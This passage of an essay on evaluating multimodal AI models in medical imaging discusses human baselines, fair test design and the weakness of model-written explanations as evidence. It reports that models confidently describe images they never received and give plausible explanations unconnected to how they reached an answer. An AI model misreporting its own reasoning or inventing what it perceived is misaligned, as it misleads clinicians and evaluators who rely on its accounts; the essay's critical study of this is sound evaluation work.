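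Firestone's method can show whether people and machines process images in similar ways, but not whether a machine understands, which Firestone treats as a separate question. The method still helps in judging claims on both sides of that question. For example, the 93.1% human score on Humanity's Sixth Sense is a fairer comparison for photographs than for long videos, because GPT-6 Astra received a limited number of still frames from the videos and people could presumably watch the whole clip.

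When models are compared with people, the choice of human standard matters as much as the conditions under which the models are tested. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what humans can do. The GPT-5 comparison instead set the human standard too low, because its "experts" were still in training. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people also get tired during long tests, while models don't.

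A fair test of the GPT-5 claim would give licensed specialists and the model the same new questions, each asked about two images with different correct answers. The specialists would need breaks and enough time. If the model got both answers right more often than the specialists did, that would be much stronger evidence that it interprets medical images better than they do.

### Why a written explanation is weak evidence

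Researchers can also ask a model how it reached its answer. Wang and colleagues present one of GPT-5's explanations as evidence that it combines images with text. The question describes a man who keeps vomiting and mentions a CT scan of his abdomen, which the model also receives as an image. GPT-5 gave a torn oesophagus as the suspected diagnosis and chose the correct next test.

GPT-5's explanation mentions the scan only as "CT changes". The other evidence it gives for the diagnosis, including blood in the vomit and a crackling feeling under the skin above the breastbone, is in the text of the question. A model could have written the same explanation without the scan, and the Stanford study found that models do confidently describe images they never received. GPT-5 also gave its answer before its reasons. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) nevertheless uses the same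 case to support the same conclusion.

An explanation is more text from the same model, and it can be plausible whether or not it describes what led to the answer. Gu and colleagues found correct answers with invented visual details, as well as medically sound explanations attached to wrong answers. Explanations still have value, because reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer. Someone who judges understanding by performance can also count a good explanation as part of that performance, provided it holds up under further questions.

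Researchers can better test whether a model used an image by altering the part its explanation relies on and checking whether the answer changes. The question GPT-5 answered about a vomiting patient would be a poor case for this test because the symptoms in the text already point to a torn oesophagus. The correct answer would probably be the same with a normal scan.
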